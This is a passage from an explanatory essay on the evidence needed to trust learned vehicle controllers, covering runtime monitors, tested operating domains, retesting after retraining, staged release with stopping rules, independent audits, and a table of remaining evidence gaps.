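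Engineers can also collect controller failures from simulation, track tests and earlier versions, then reproduce them with the monitor running. Three hundred varied failures of this kind would be better evidence than 300 arbitrary bad commands, because they include the conditions that made the controller fail. The collection still leaves out undiscovered failures, so the company should allow for some failures that also disable the monitor. If about 600 successful demands show that the monitor misses at most 0.5%, the target allows about one controller failure in 200 to disable the monitor as well.

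### Staying within the tested conditions

The 30,000 hours are evidence only for conditions like those the vehicles drove in. Five months from April to August would include no ice and few dark evenings, so the company would have to exclude winter from the operational design domain or test through it. It might limit the vehicles to named streets, daylight and temperatures above 3 °C.

The vehicle also has to detect when it has left that domain and stop somewhere safe. If it spends 1% of its hours outside the domain without detecting this, and fails 100 times as often there, its average failure rate nearly doubles. The detector therefore needs its own tests, including in conditions close to each of the domain's limits. Hawkins and colleagues also require developers to monitor their main assumptions during operation and to plan what happens when one fails.

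A regulator can limit its approval to a specific domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain for Waymo in November 2025, and Waymo then submitted an updated passenger safety plan to a second state regulator.

### Evidence that survives retraining

When the company retrains the controller, the 30,000 hours no longer count in full, but the monitor's 300 demands still do if the monitor and brakes haven't changed. The company can therefore shorten the retesting by relying more on the monitor. If 3,000 successful demands show that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000, the controller can fail up to 10⁻³ times per hour. Each new version then needs 3,000 failure-free hours, which takes the 20 vehicles 15 days.

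Independence between the controller and the monitor then matters even more, because causes that also make the monitor fail must account for fewer than one in 1,000 controller failures. A retrained controller may fail in new ways, so engineers have to search for its failures again and check that the monitor catches them.

The written argument also needs updating when the controller changes. Engineers usually write it by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes using software to generate parts of it for an automated parking system. Such tools can repeat the checks for each version, but someone still has to judge whether the old argument fits the new controller.

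### Staged release and stopping rules

A gradual release limits the harm if the safety case is wrong. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo releases each version in phases, on a preset plan, and caps the fleet's mileage. The company can also suspend the service if monitoring reveals a new risk. Its twelve criteria have no automatic order of priority, though a single event has blocked a release before. Without an automatic order, Waymo can use its judgment in unusual cases, but commercial pressure can also influence the decision more easily.

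The delivery company could set numerical stopping rules. Suppose it caps the first stage without attendants at 100,000 hours, which 100 vehicles would complete in 100 days, and stops the fleet after a single dangerous failure. If the vehicles exactly meet the target, the chance of stopping them during this stage is about 10%. If a common cause raises their rate of dangerous failures to eleven times the target, the chance is about 66%, so the rule is useful but would miss such a fleet about a third of the time.

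A second rule can count the monitor's necessary interventions, which are much more common. A controller at its limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour would need about ten in 100,000 hours. If the company pauses the release at 17, it has about a 3% chance of pausing a controller exactly at the limit and a 78% chance of pausing one with twice that rate. The count leaves out failures the monitor missed, so it can't be used to detect a common cause. The company should therefore also pause whenever the controller and the scanner develop faults at the same time, even if nobody is hurt.

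The company has to set these numbers before the release. If managers see the count first, they can always find a reason why 17 isn't too many. Jang and colleagues do the same in their deploy-or-abstain method. Before testing a policy, they specify the expected conditions, the acceptable failure probability, the permitted chance of a wrong approval, and the fallback controller.

### Reports that outsiders can check

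The company should report its hours, collisions, near misses and necessary interventions separately for each software version and location. Waymo does part of this by publishing its mileage and a list of the federal reports behind its crash counts, so that other researchers can repeat the calculation.

Published totals still depend on how the company classifies each event. An independent auditor could take a random sample of events that the company marked as harmless and check the original recordings. If the auditor agreed on all of 300, that would show at 95% confidence that the company had misclassified fewer than 1% of the events it marked as harmless. The auditor would also need some raw driving data, because the company's software may not have logged every event. Companies can reasonably object to publishing video and designs, but a regulator or auditor can examine both confidentially.

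### Which evidence exists

The table lists the main reasons for hesitation and the evidence that would address each one. For most of these reasons, someone has produced such evidence for a small system, a limited service or a function with little authority. The biggest gaps are in evidence of independence and in data that outsiders can check.

| Reason for hesitation | Evidence that would answer it | Does it exist yet? |
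|---|---|---|
| Small errors compound in the control loop | Long tests of the finished controller in use, or a proof with measured limits on disturbances | Partly. Proofs exist for small networks, and Waymo has a long record for its whole service |
| A network has no simple stability margin | A guaranteed margin at every state the machine may reach | Only for controllers trained with a mathematical model of the plant |
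| Engineers can't trace or cover the code in the usual way | Checked data, independent tests and measured behaviour of the finished model | Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on such evidence for a low-risk adviser, but no accepted method exists for the two highest assurance levels |
| The objective may be wrong | Tests of real outcomes by people who didn't design the objective | In simulation, including Imrie and colleagues' vehicle |
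| Conditions may differ from the training data | A declared domain and tests showing that the system detects when it has left it | Partly. Developers declare domains, but Waymo's cars still entered closed construction zones |
| Dangerous failures are too rare to test for | Enough failure-free operation, or a tested monitor with evidence of independence | For injury crashes on Waymo's surface streets, but not for deaths or for aviation's strictest limits |
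| The monitor may fail along with the controller | Deliberate shared faults, and real controller failures reproduced with the monitor running | No public results at the level the delivery example needs |
| Human supervisors may miss errors | Tests of ordinary users on rare failures that give no warning | Yes, and the results are discouraging: 28% of drivers in one track study hit the obstacle |
| Retraining may break something that worked | An unchanged monitor, and new tests of each version | On the X-62A, with safety pilots on board |
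| One fault may affect a whole fleet | Staged release with mileage caps and fixed stopping rules | Waymo describes such a process but doesn't publish its limits |
| Outsiders can't check a company's claims | Mileage, full incident reports and random samples of raw data | Partly for Waymo, much less for Tesla and Apollo Go |
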